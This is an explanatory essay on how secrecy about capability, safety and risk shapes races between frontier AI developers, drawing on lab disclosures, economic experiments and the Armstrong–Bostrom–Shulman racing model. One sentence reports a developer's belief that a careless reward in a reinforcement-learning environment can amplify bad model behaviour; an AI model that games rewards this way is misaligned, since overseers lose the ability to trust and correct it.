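# Private and Asymmetric Information About Capabilities and Safety Among AI Competitors

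## What AI developers know about each other and what they hide

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most advanced AI systems and keep much of that work secret from one another. Firms in most industries do the same, but AI differs because many of the people running these companies think a sufficiently advanced system, built without enough care, could cause an accident that harms everyone, including the winner of the race. Here, "disaster" means such an accident, whoever causes it. A "developer" is any company or state project that builds these advanced systems, and its "rivals" are the other developers.

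How much care a developer takes depends partly on what it believes about its rivals, and secrecy shapes those beliefs. In economics, information is private when one party knows a fact that its rivals do not, and asymmetric when the parties know different things about the same matter, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't. If nobody knows how hard it will be to control a machine much smarter than people, that uncertainty is shared rather than asymmetric, though each developer may still have its own private guess.

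### Four hidden facts

Capability is how far a developer's technology has advanced. Rivals can try out a company's released models, but not its internal models, which it uses or tests without releasing. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index combines results from many benchmark tests.

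A developer's safety level is how much precaution it takes. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for success. 机器之心 reports that the company believes a careless reward in even one of them can amplify bad behaviour. Competitors cannot see how many hours Anthropic's staff spend checking those rewards.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Rivals know about the announcement, but they cannot look inside the data centres to see whether the run has begun. A developer could also pause without announcing it.

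The last kind of information is the risk estimate, a developer's own judgement of how likely its work is to cause a disaster. Anthropic publishes risk reports, but its August 2026 report also had a private version, which the company shared with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the February report also relied heavily on non-public evidence. A rival that has only the public text can read the conclusion but has little means of checking it.

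A rival that learns one of these facts does not thereby learn the others. An impressive product launch shows what a developer can build, but not how much testing came before it. A pause might mean that the developer has seen something alarming or run short of chips.

### Why careful developers may hurry

Take two equally capable developers, A and B. Each can work carefully or hurry. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time; if only one hurries, it wins 80 times in 100. A careful winner never causes a disaster. A hurried winner causes one 30 times in 100, and then both get nothing. The average results, with A's first, are these:

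| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 20, 56 |
| A hurries | 56, 20 | 35, 35 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. If both developers are careful, either could raise its expected payoff from 50 to 56 by hurrying, so that is not an equilibrium. Both hurrying is an equilibrium, because a developer that slowed down alone would fall from 35 to 20. So both hurry and each expects 35, with a 30% chance of disaster, although both would prefer the outcome where each gets 50 and there is no danger.

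Nobody in the example is reckless or misinformed. But the result depends on assuming that losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. If the loser valued a rival's safe victory at 40, a developer facing a careful rival would get 64 by hurrying and 70 by staying careful. Both could then stay careful, as long as each expected the other to.

### Achievements and techniques

A project can hide its progress, its methods, or both. The Manhattan Project hid both, keeping its existence and its bomb designs secret. AI companies guard their techniques closely but are more open about their achievements, at least once they have a product to sell.

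METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

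In principle, a developer can show rivals how well its models perform without teaching them how to catch up, because a test score doesn't reveal how a model was trained. In practice, disclosure still gives away a little. Competitors learn from a striking result that some way to achieve it exists and is worth looking for, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

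### What rivals can work out for themselves

Released models are the easiest to study, since competitors can buy access and test them. Public test scores show large changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with newer "reasoning" models improving two to three times as fast as the older kind. However, those three measures draw mainly on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth.

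Public scores can also reveal differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that continues into late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and that both changes are visible in the ordinary public index. Outsiders could see Anthropic's speedup but not the technique behind it, and the cause is disputed. It may have come from AI agents helping with the research, or from the large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had adopted a year earlier.

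Outsiders can also sometimes infer what a developer privately believes from a single published number. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in a piece among METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Kwa's estimate was close to the company's private one, though the two measure somewhat different things, so the match may be partly luck.

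Others had the same number but did not reach the same conclusion. Tom Davidson, who writes on this subject for the research group Forethought, admitted after METR's inside look that AI was speeding up AI research much more than expected (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*).

Chips are harder to hide than software. Epoch AI reports in its *AI scaling* pages that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. It is much harder for outsiders to tell how much of a company's computing went into a particular model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high.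 Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

That total includes the later training stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which treats this as bad news for any treaty that would rely on monitoring large computers. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, computation is a poorer guide to capability than it used to be. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training computation and tracked ability fairly well, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, so a company that ranks its rivals by their chips will underrate one with few chips and good techniques.

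Developers can also learn about each other from executives' public remarks and trade reporting. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a forthcoming model as two years of research bearing fruit at once, and industry analysts had already reported that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that these public facts largely explain the jump that OpenAI's own figures later showed. That may well be right, but gw made the argument after seeing the figures, which is easier than predicting them.

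Staff who change employers know what worked and what failed at their old company. This knowledge is mostly about technique, but it also includes a sense of the old employer's position, which goes out of date within months. Spies and thieves also tend to target methods. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Outsiders can't tell how accurate a picture competitors get through these channels, because successful spies don't disclose what they learn.

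Nearly all of what AI developers know about each other concerns capability. Benchmarks and satellite photographs don't show how many hours a rival spends on testing or how worried its scientists are, so developers tend to know much less about how careful their rivals are than about how fast they are moving.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI gave its rivals a much better view of one part of its capability when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability p to the fragment of text that comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p over all the steps. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.

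Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that publishing the company's curve gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He supported publishing it anyway because he considered shared safety measures urgent. Each developer could commit not to pass a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the publication rare transparency from a closed lab. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve.

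The record covers the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line is fitted to only a few models, and 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times.

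A competitor could learn a good deal from the loss figures OpenAI has shared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training stages. The figures also include an internal model with a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. That gap amounts to a little over two months of progress at the recent pace, though it would have taken well over a year at the earlier one.

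The same figures can mislead a rival who relies on loss alone. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model (0.876 against 0.902), but a much worse score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (137 against 149), because reinforcement learning after pretraining made o3 stronger and loss does not measure that improvement. The capabilities index also shows no speed-up in 2026 to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed METR note that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

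The two companies' curves also don't show who is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The gap between the 0.237 loss of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and Astra's 0.761 therefore doesn't show which model is better. Competitors also have to trust the figures, and a developer may have reasons to misstate them. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a company under a loss limit could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

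### When a hidden fact comes out

Whether such disclosures make the race safer depends on how their readers respond. In the example of A and B, suppose that B hurries in any case and A does not know where it stands. The two may be level, as before, in which case A does better by hurrying (35 against 20). Or A may be so far ahead that it wins 90 times in 100 if careful and every time if it hurries, in which case it does better by taking care (90 against 70). A should therefore take care if it thinks its chance of being ahead is above three in seven.

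Suppose A correctly puts its chance of being ahead at 50%. If A doesn't learn whether it is ahead, it is careful, and the probability of disaster averages 13.5%. If it does learn, it stays careful when ahead but hurries when level, and the average rises to 16.5%. If the chance of being ahead is instead only 30%, A always hurries when it doesn't know, and the probability of disaster is 30%. Learning the truth would lower it to about 22%. The race and the hidden fact are the same in both cases, and only A's starting belief differs. Assessing any secret in an AI race therefore means asking who would act differently if the hidden fact became known, and whether disaster would become more or less likely.

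## Laboratory games in which players see each other's choices

Researchers can study how people respond to new information by paying them to play a simple game and controlling what each player sees. They designed most of the relevant games with climate change in mind. Climate change resembles an AI accident in that everyone suffers if too few people take precautions. In these games, players' contributions to preventing the disaster represent a developer's safety level.

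### The collective-risk game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, all six kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the treatment. The money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so no player got it back.

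The obvious way to reach the target is for everyone to pay €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The group is clearly better off preventing the disaster only when the risk is 90%.

Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%, as Janssen (2014) recounts in *The Influence of Transparency on Investments in Climate Protecting*. Some groups that failed at 90% fell only slightly short, which is the worst way to fail because the players had contributed most of the money needed and then usually lost what they had left.

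The players were anonymous, but before each decision they learned what every member of the group had paid in the previous round, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a later theoretical study of the game. They all started with the same sum and knew the odds of disaster, so the only thing a player could hide was what he or she planned to do next.

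### How players use what they see

Players who see others contributing can match them, and players who see someone freeloading can stop contributing. Stopping is a crude punishment because it makes disaster more likely for the whole group, including those who contributed.

In a 2006 game by Milinski and colleagues, rounds of paying into a climate account alternated with rounds in which each player could give €1.50 to another member, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Janssen reports that players who had paid nothing in a public climate round received gifts less often than players who had paid nothing in an anonymous one. People also paid into the account more often when others could see who had paid.

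Seeing each other's choices can also discourage the people who contribute most. In a team experiment by Mohnen, Pokorny and Sliwka (2008), people who saw that they had done more than their partner cut back sharply, while those who had done less increased their effort by a smaller amount. Total effort was still higher than when effort was hidden, perhaps because people worked harder from the start when they knew their partner would see.

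Players can also use a visible record to make up for a bad start. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had a computer play the first three rounds of the collective-risk game. In some groups it paid €2 a round for every player. In others it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, leaving those three richer when the players took over. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. The poorer players did not cover the shortfall, so an unequal group could succeed only if the richer players paid extra. When players could also announce non-binding payment plans, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. These differences are rough because each version had only ten groups, but announcing plans seems to have helped the unequal groups in a way that the record of past payments alone did not.

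### Hiding the contributions

Janssen tested the effect of visibility directly by running the 90% version of the game with 162 students at the University of Paderborn. Twelve groups saw each member's payment after every round, while fifteen saw only the total in the account.

Ten of the 12 groups with the full view reached the target (83%), as did 11 of the 15 with the partial view (73%). If visibility made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 44% of the time. The average payment was almost the same in both conditions. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take roughly 500 groups, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from visibility.

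The full-view groups also did much better than Milinski's groups, half of which had failed under nearly identical rules. Janssen suggests that his players took the task more seriously because they had read a fact sheet on climate change and their payments bought real carbon offsets. Results differed more between the two laboratories than between groups that could see individual payments and groups that could not.

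Players with Janssen's partial view could still see whether the group was on schedule and pay more if it was not, though they didn't know who had paid too little. AI developers have neither a running total of their rivals' precautions nor an agreed target to compare it with.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied the effect of an uncertain target. In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 chips to contribute or keep. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the target, every member lost about €15.

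In half the groups, the players knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss. In the other half, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had contributed. All players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, and everyone saw the proposals and pledges. They then contributed at the same time and learned each other's actual contributions only afterwards.

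Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, compared with none of the 20 that didn't know it. Groups that knew the threshold contributed about 153 chips on average, and the others contributed about 79. Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain for half the groups of each kind, which had no significant effect.

Contributions collapse when the threshold is uncertain because each chip then does less to prevent disaster. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips. A player who withholds five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15, so contributing is better. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth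 €2 to the ten players together, so all of them would gain if everyone contributed, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

Pledges did not help players who faced an unknown threshold. They pledged slightly more than players who knew the threshold (about 15.7 chips each against 14.6) and then gave roughly half of what they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. In both cases the pledges were what economists call cheap talk, meaning claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. But with a known threshold, a player who believed the others' pledges had a good reason to keep his or her own.

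A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, sets out the theory's prediction that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is below a sharp dividing line and fail when it is above. With the stakes of the 2012 game, the range of possible thresholds would have to be narrower than about 16 chips, instead of 100, before an expensive chip was worth its cost to the person contributing it. Better knowledge of a danger may therefore change very little until it becomes quite precise. Still, players who face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players who face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

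### Private information about the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg's players were all equally uninformed, but in *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), players could find out more than their partners knew. Students played in pairs, each with 10 units of money, and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was 10 or 20 with equal probability. If the pair's contributions met it, each player received 15 units. If not, they lost what they had contributed.

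Some players could pay 10 euro cents for a private signal that was right 90% of the time about which threshold applied. In one version nobody knew whether their partner had bought a signal. In another, both players saw who had bought one, but still not what it had indicated. Without any signals, pairs met the threshold 27% of the time. The success rates with signals were:

| | Purchases hidden | Purchases visible |
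|---|---|---|
| Neither player bought a signal | 24% | 19% |
| One player bought a signal | 30% | 29% |
| Both players bought a signal | 54% | 69% |
| All pairs | 39% | 50% |

If both players buy a signal, their signals agree 82% of the time (both right, 0.9 × 0.9, or both wrong, 0.1 × 0.1). A player who gets a "high threshold" signal and knows that the partner also bought a signal can expect the two to match, and can risk contributing everything. A player who can't see whether the partner bought a signal has to allow for a partner who has none and will contribute little. Stangenberg and Xu found that buyers contributed more when they saw that their partner had bought a signal and less when they saw that their partner hadn't. Players chose whether to buy, so part of the 69% may reflect the sort of person who buys a signal.

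The closest parallel in AI would be developers knowing that their rivals had commissioned a serious study of some danger, but not knowing its results. Similar knowledge was enough to help in this game, but the players had no reason to race each other, and they risked missing a gain rather than suffering a disaster.

Other experiments have found that information can do harm. Stangenberg and Xu cite a 2024 experiment by Deb and colleagues in which groups of four, whose members faced different risks, could buy information about an uncertain catastrophe threshold. Buying it could make the groups less likely to prevent the catastrophe, partly because players did not adjust their beliefs enough in response to it. Stangenberg and Xu also cite Aksoy and Krasteva (2020), who told some players how much a shared fund would return. Contributions rose in groups that had been stingy and fell in groups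 that had been generous. As in the numerical example of developers A and B, the effect of the information depended on how people behaved without it.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game that, unlike the climate games, has a winner. The experiment paired 340 people online, and each ran a company in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. All players also earned small sums each round, which were higher for unsafe moves.

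A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. After every round, each player saw the other's last move, total earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race.

Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The rules help explain why. In a nine-round race (the average length) against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90% treatment, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

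Fernández Domingos and Han found that the opponent's last move had the strongest influence on whether a player made an unsafe move. In their simpler analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. That estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to make another. Position is also hard to separate from temperament, because players usually get ahead by making unsafe moves. The researchers turned to these questions only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn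 against reading the results as cause and effect.

They also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. Two of its four strategies copy the opponent's last move, one after starting safe and the other after starting unsafe. The copier that starts safe does best when the maximum risk is 90%, the copier that starts unsafe does best at 60%, and always being unsafe does best at 10%. Copying requires seeing the opponent's moves, so hiding them would rule out both the strategy that keeps the race safe at 90% and the one that makes it dangerous at 60%.

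Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency could relieve the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. This is plausible for developers that would be careful if they could see their rivals being careful too. But all players in the experiment could fully see each other's choices, so the data don't show whether seeing less would have made them act more or less safely. More than half of the moves that players saw and could copy were unsafe.

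### Secrecy in the "Intelligence Rising" games

Before this experiment, the main evidence on how people behave in an AI race came from role-playing. In "Intelligence Rising", a tabletop exercise that began in 2018, participants play governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024.

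Theft of trained models, or of the methods behind them, was among the most common events in the games. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. These findings come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, with no comparison group, and players may have spied and lied partly because they expected this in an AI race. But the games let players misrepresent their own safety efforts, whereas in the laboratory experiments a computer reported every move truthfully.

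### What an experiment on hidden capability would need

None of these experiments hid how capable a player was. In the AI race, both players moved at the same speeds and saw each other's exact position, so one could be ahead but not secretly more capable. They also saw each other's precautions perfectly, which real developers can't do. A setback in that race hurt only the winner, whereas the climate games have a shared disaster but no reward for getting ahead of the others.

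To test the effect of hidden capability, an experimenter could give players different speeds and compare three conditions: neither player knows either speed, each knows only their own, or both know both speeds. Formal models predict that rivals who learn they are nearly equal in capability will cut safety, so the experimenter would also need to vary the gap between the speeds. Players would see each other's safe and unsafe moves in only half of the races, which would separate the effect of knowing a rival's capability from that of knowing its safety level. A setback would wipe out both players' earnings. Later versions could let the loser keep something when the rival won safely, or let players make claims about their speed that might be false.

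The experiment would have 12 treatments, combining three knowledge conditions, two sizes of gap and two levels of visibility. With 50 pairs in each treatment, about as many as in the smaller treatments of the 2026 race, it would need 1,200 people. That study paid each participant at most £7, so at the same rates payments would total at most £8,400.

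## The first model: why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk

The prediction that developers will cut safety when they learn they are nearly level comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which uses a few lines of algebra to model a race to build the first AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper, and a journal version followed in 2016. In the model, developers can be safer when they know less about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

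### The rules of the race

In the model, n developers compete to build a technology first. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

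Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one developer succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between developers. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at an enmity of 0.4, a developer considers losing to a safe rival 40% as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example of A and B, a loser who valued a rival's safe victory at 40 out of 100 had an enmity of 0.6.

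The number µ is the largest possible gap in capability between developers, so it determines how much skipping precautions can help a developer compete. Going from full safety to none always adds 1 to a developer's score. If µ is 2, a weak developer may be unable to catch a strong one even by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.5, dropping every precaution is enough to overtake any fully careful rival. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take no precautions.

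The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race* notes that the model fits not only AI but any technology in which the winner gets an outsized share of the benefits and developers can speed up by being less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three scenarios. With no information, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each knows only its own. With public information, everyone knows everyone's. Developers never observe each other's safety levels, so they have to work out what a sensible rival would do.

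### How much safety each developer chooses

With no information, all developers are in the same position and choose the same safety level s. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so winning instead of losing adds es, and the expected gain is εes/µ. But the developer would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra danger of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals this reduction, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

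With private information, a developer's safety depends on its own capability, x. Suppose that each of two developers chooses s = x/k, for some constant k. A rival whose capability is higher by a small amount δ then has a score higher by only δ(1 − 1/k), because it uses part of its advantage for safety. By cutting its safety by ε, a developer can therefore overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − 1/k) higher than its own. It gains es each time this turns a loss into a win, but loses ε whenever it would have won anyway, which has probability x/µ. The expected gain and loss are equal when k = 1 + e. For n developers, the same reasoning gives k = 1 + e(n − 1).

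With public information, only the gap Δ between the strongest developer and the runner-up matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from staying behind. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s = Δ/e, or chooses full safety if the gap is at least e. The leader would be overtaken if it chose more safety than this, and choosing less would add danger without making it more likely to win. The runner-up chooses safety s − Δ, which leaves it just short of winning.

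Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster in each scenario:

| Scenario | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No information | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Private information | x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Public information | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

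When µ is small, the winner's safety is its capability divided by k under private information, and its lead over the runner-up divided by e under public information. The strongest of n developers has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1) and an average lead of µ/(n + 1).

### Races between two developers

These are the probabilities of disaster for two developers at two levels of enmity and two values of µ:

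| Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, the race becomes more dangerous as the developers know more. With no information, µ/(en) is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both developers take full precautions. With private information, k is 2 and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or one third. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five twelfths.

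In the bottom row, the risk rises from 50% to 78% when each competitor learns its own capability, then falls to 67% when each also learns its rival's. With k at 1.5, the winner's average safety under private information is 0.33/1.5, or 22%. Under public information, average safety is the average lead of 0.17 divided by an enmity of 0.5, or 33%.

The developers also lose from the extra danger. Before they learn anything, each has an equal chance of winning, so its expected payoff rises with the winner's average safety. In the top row, that payoff is 0.50 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information. If they could, both developers would agree in advance not to learn their capabilities.

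### Weak winners and close races

When each developer knows only its own capability, strong developers are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak ones take risks because they expect to lose. Their recklessness does no harm when they lose, which they usually do. A reckless developer can win only if all its rivals are weak too. When developers also know their rivals' capabilities, even a very strong one takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

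Take the race in the top row and suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. Under private information, the leader knows only that it is fairly strong and chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose the weaker developer's capability is 0.3. Under private information, the leader can't tell the difference, so the risk is still 25%. Under public information, the leader sees that it is safely ahead and takes full precautions.

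Making capabilities public therefore makes some races much safer and others much more dangerous, so the average effect depends on how often each kind occurs. In the same race, when capabilities are private, the winner's safety is below one half only if both capabilities are below 1, which happens 25% of the time. When capabilities are public, it is below one half whenever the gap between them is under 0.5, which happens 44% of the time.

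Both risks fall as µ rises, but the risk under private information falls faster. The probability that all n developers are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, while the probability that the top two are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. With two developers, full enmity and a µ of 10, the risk is about 1% under private information and 10% under public information.

When µ is small, private information loses its advantage because no developer is strong enough to feel secure. In the bottom row of the table, even a developer with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only one third, since its rival's capability is hidden and could be almost as high. If capabilities are public, a leader who is ahead by more than one sixth can choose a higher safety level than that, and leads this large occur in 44% of races.

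### More information does not always raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues point out in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Readers often repeat the abstract's simpler account, in which danger keeps increasing as developers learn more about themselves and each other, but the formulas don't support it.

The formulas give a slightly stronger result. If µ is less than e, and e is less than 1, public information is safer than private information for any number of developers. If e is exactly 1 and µ is no more than 1, the two are equally dangerous. For larger µ, the order eventually reverses. With two developers and an enmity of 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once µ exceeds about 1.67.

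Throughout the model, however, having no information is never more dangerous than having private or public information. The EA Forum summary describes the result more carefully than the abstract does, saying that risk rises when developers move from no information to either private or public information. It calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

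True information can hurt the competitors who receive it. Someone making a decision alone can always ignore a fact, but a competitor also has to deal with rivals who have learned it and changed their plans. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with pointing out in 1960 that information can have negative value in strategic situations.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests encouraging developers to share what they know when µ and enmity (e) are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. This advice would be difficult to apply to AI because nobody has measured µ or e for a real race.

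### Enmity and the number of rivals

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three scenarios, unless the risk is already zero. With µ at 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk under public information from 42% to 23%, a larger reduction than making capabilities private. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

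Bova and colleagues studied another method, the Windfall Clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The loser then has less to fear because the winner keeps less. If developers pledge a share τ of the prize, and regard the donation as d times as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity is e multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For example, if e is 1, developers pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625. In the race with a µ of 2, this lowers the risk from 42% to 28% under public information and from 33% to 22% under private information.

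Bova and colleagues also found that developers who signed up before knowing each other's capabilities would rarely want to withdraw after learning them. However, the calculation assumes that the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with profits on that scale might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

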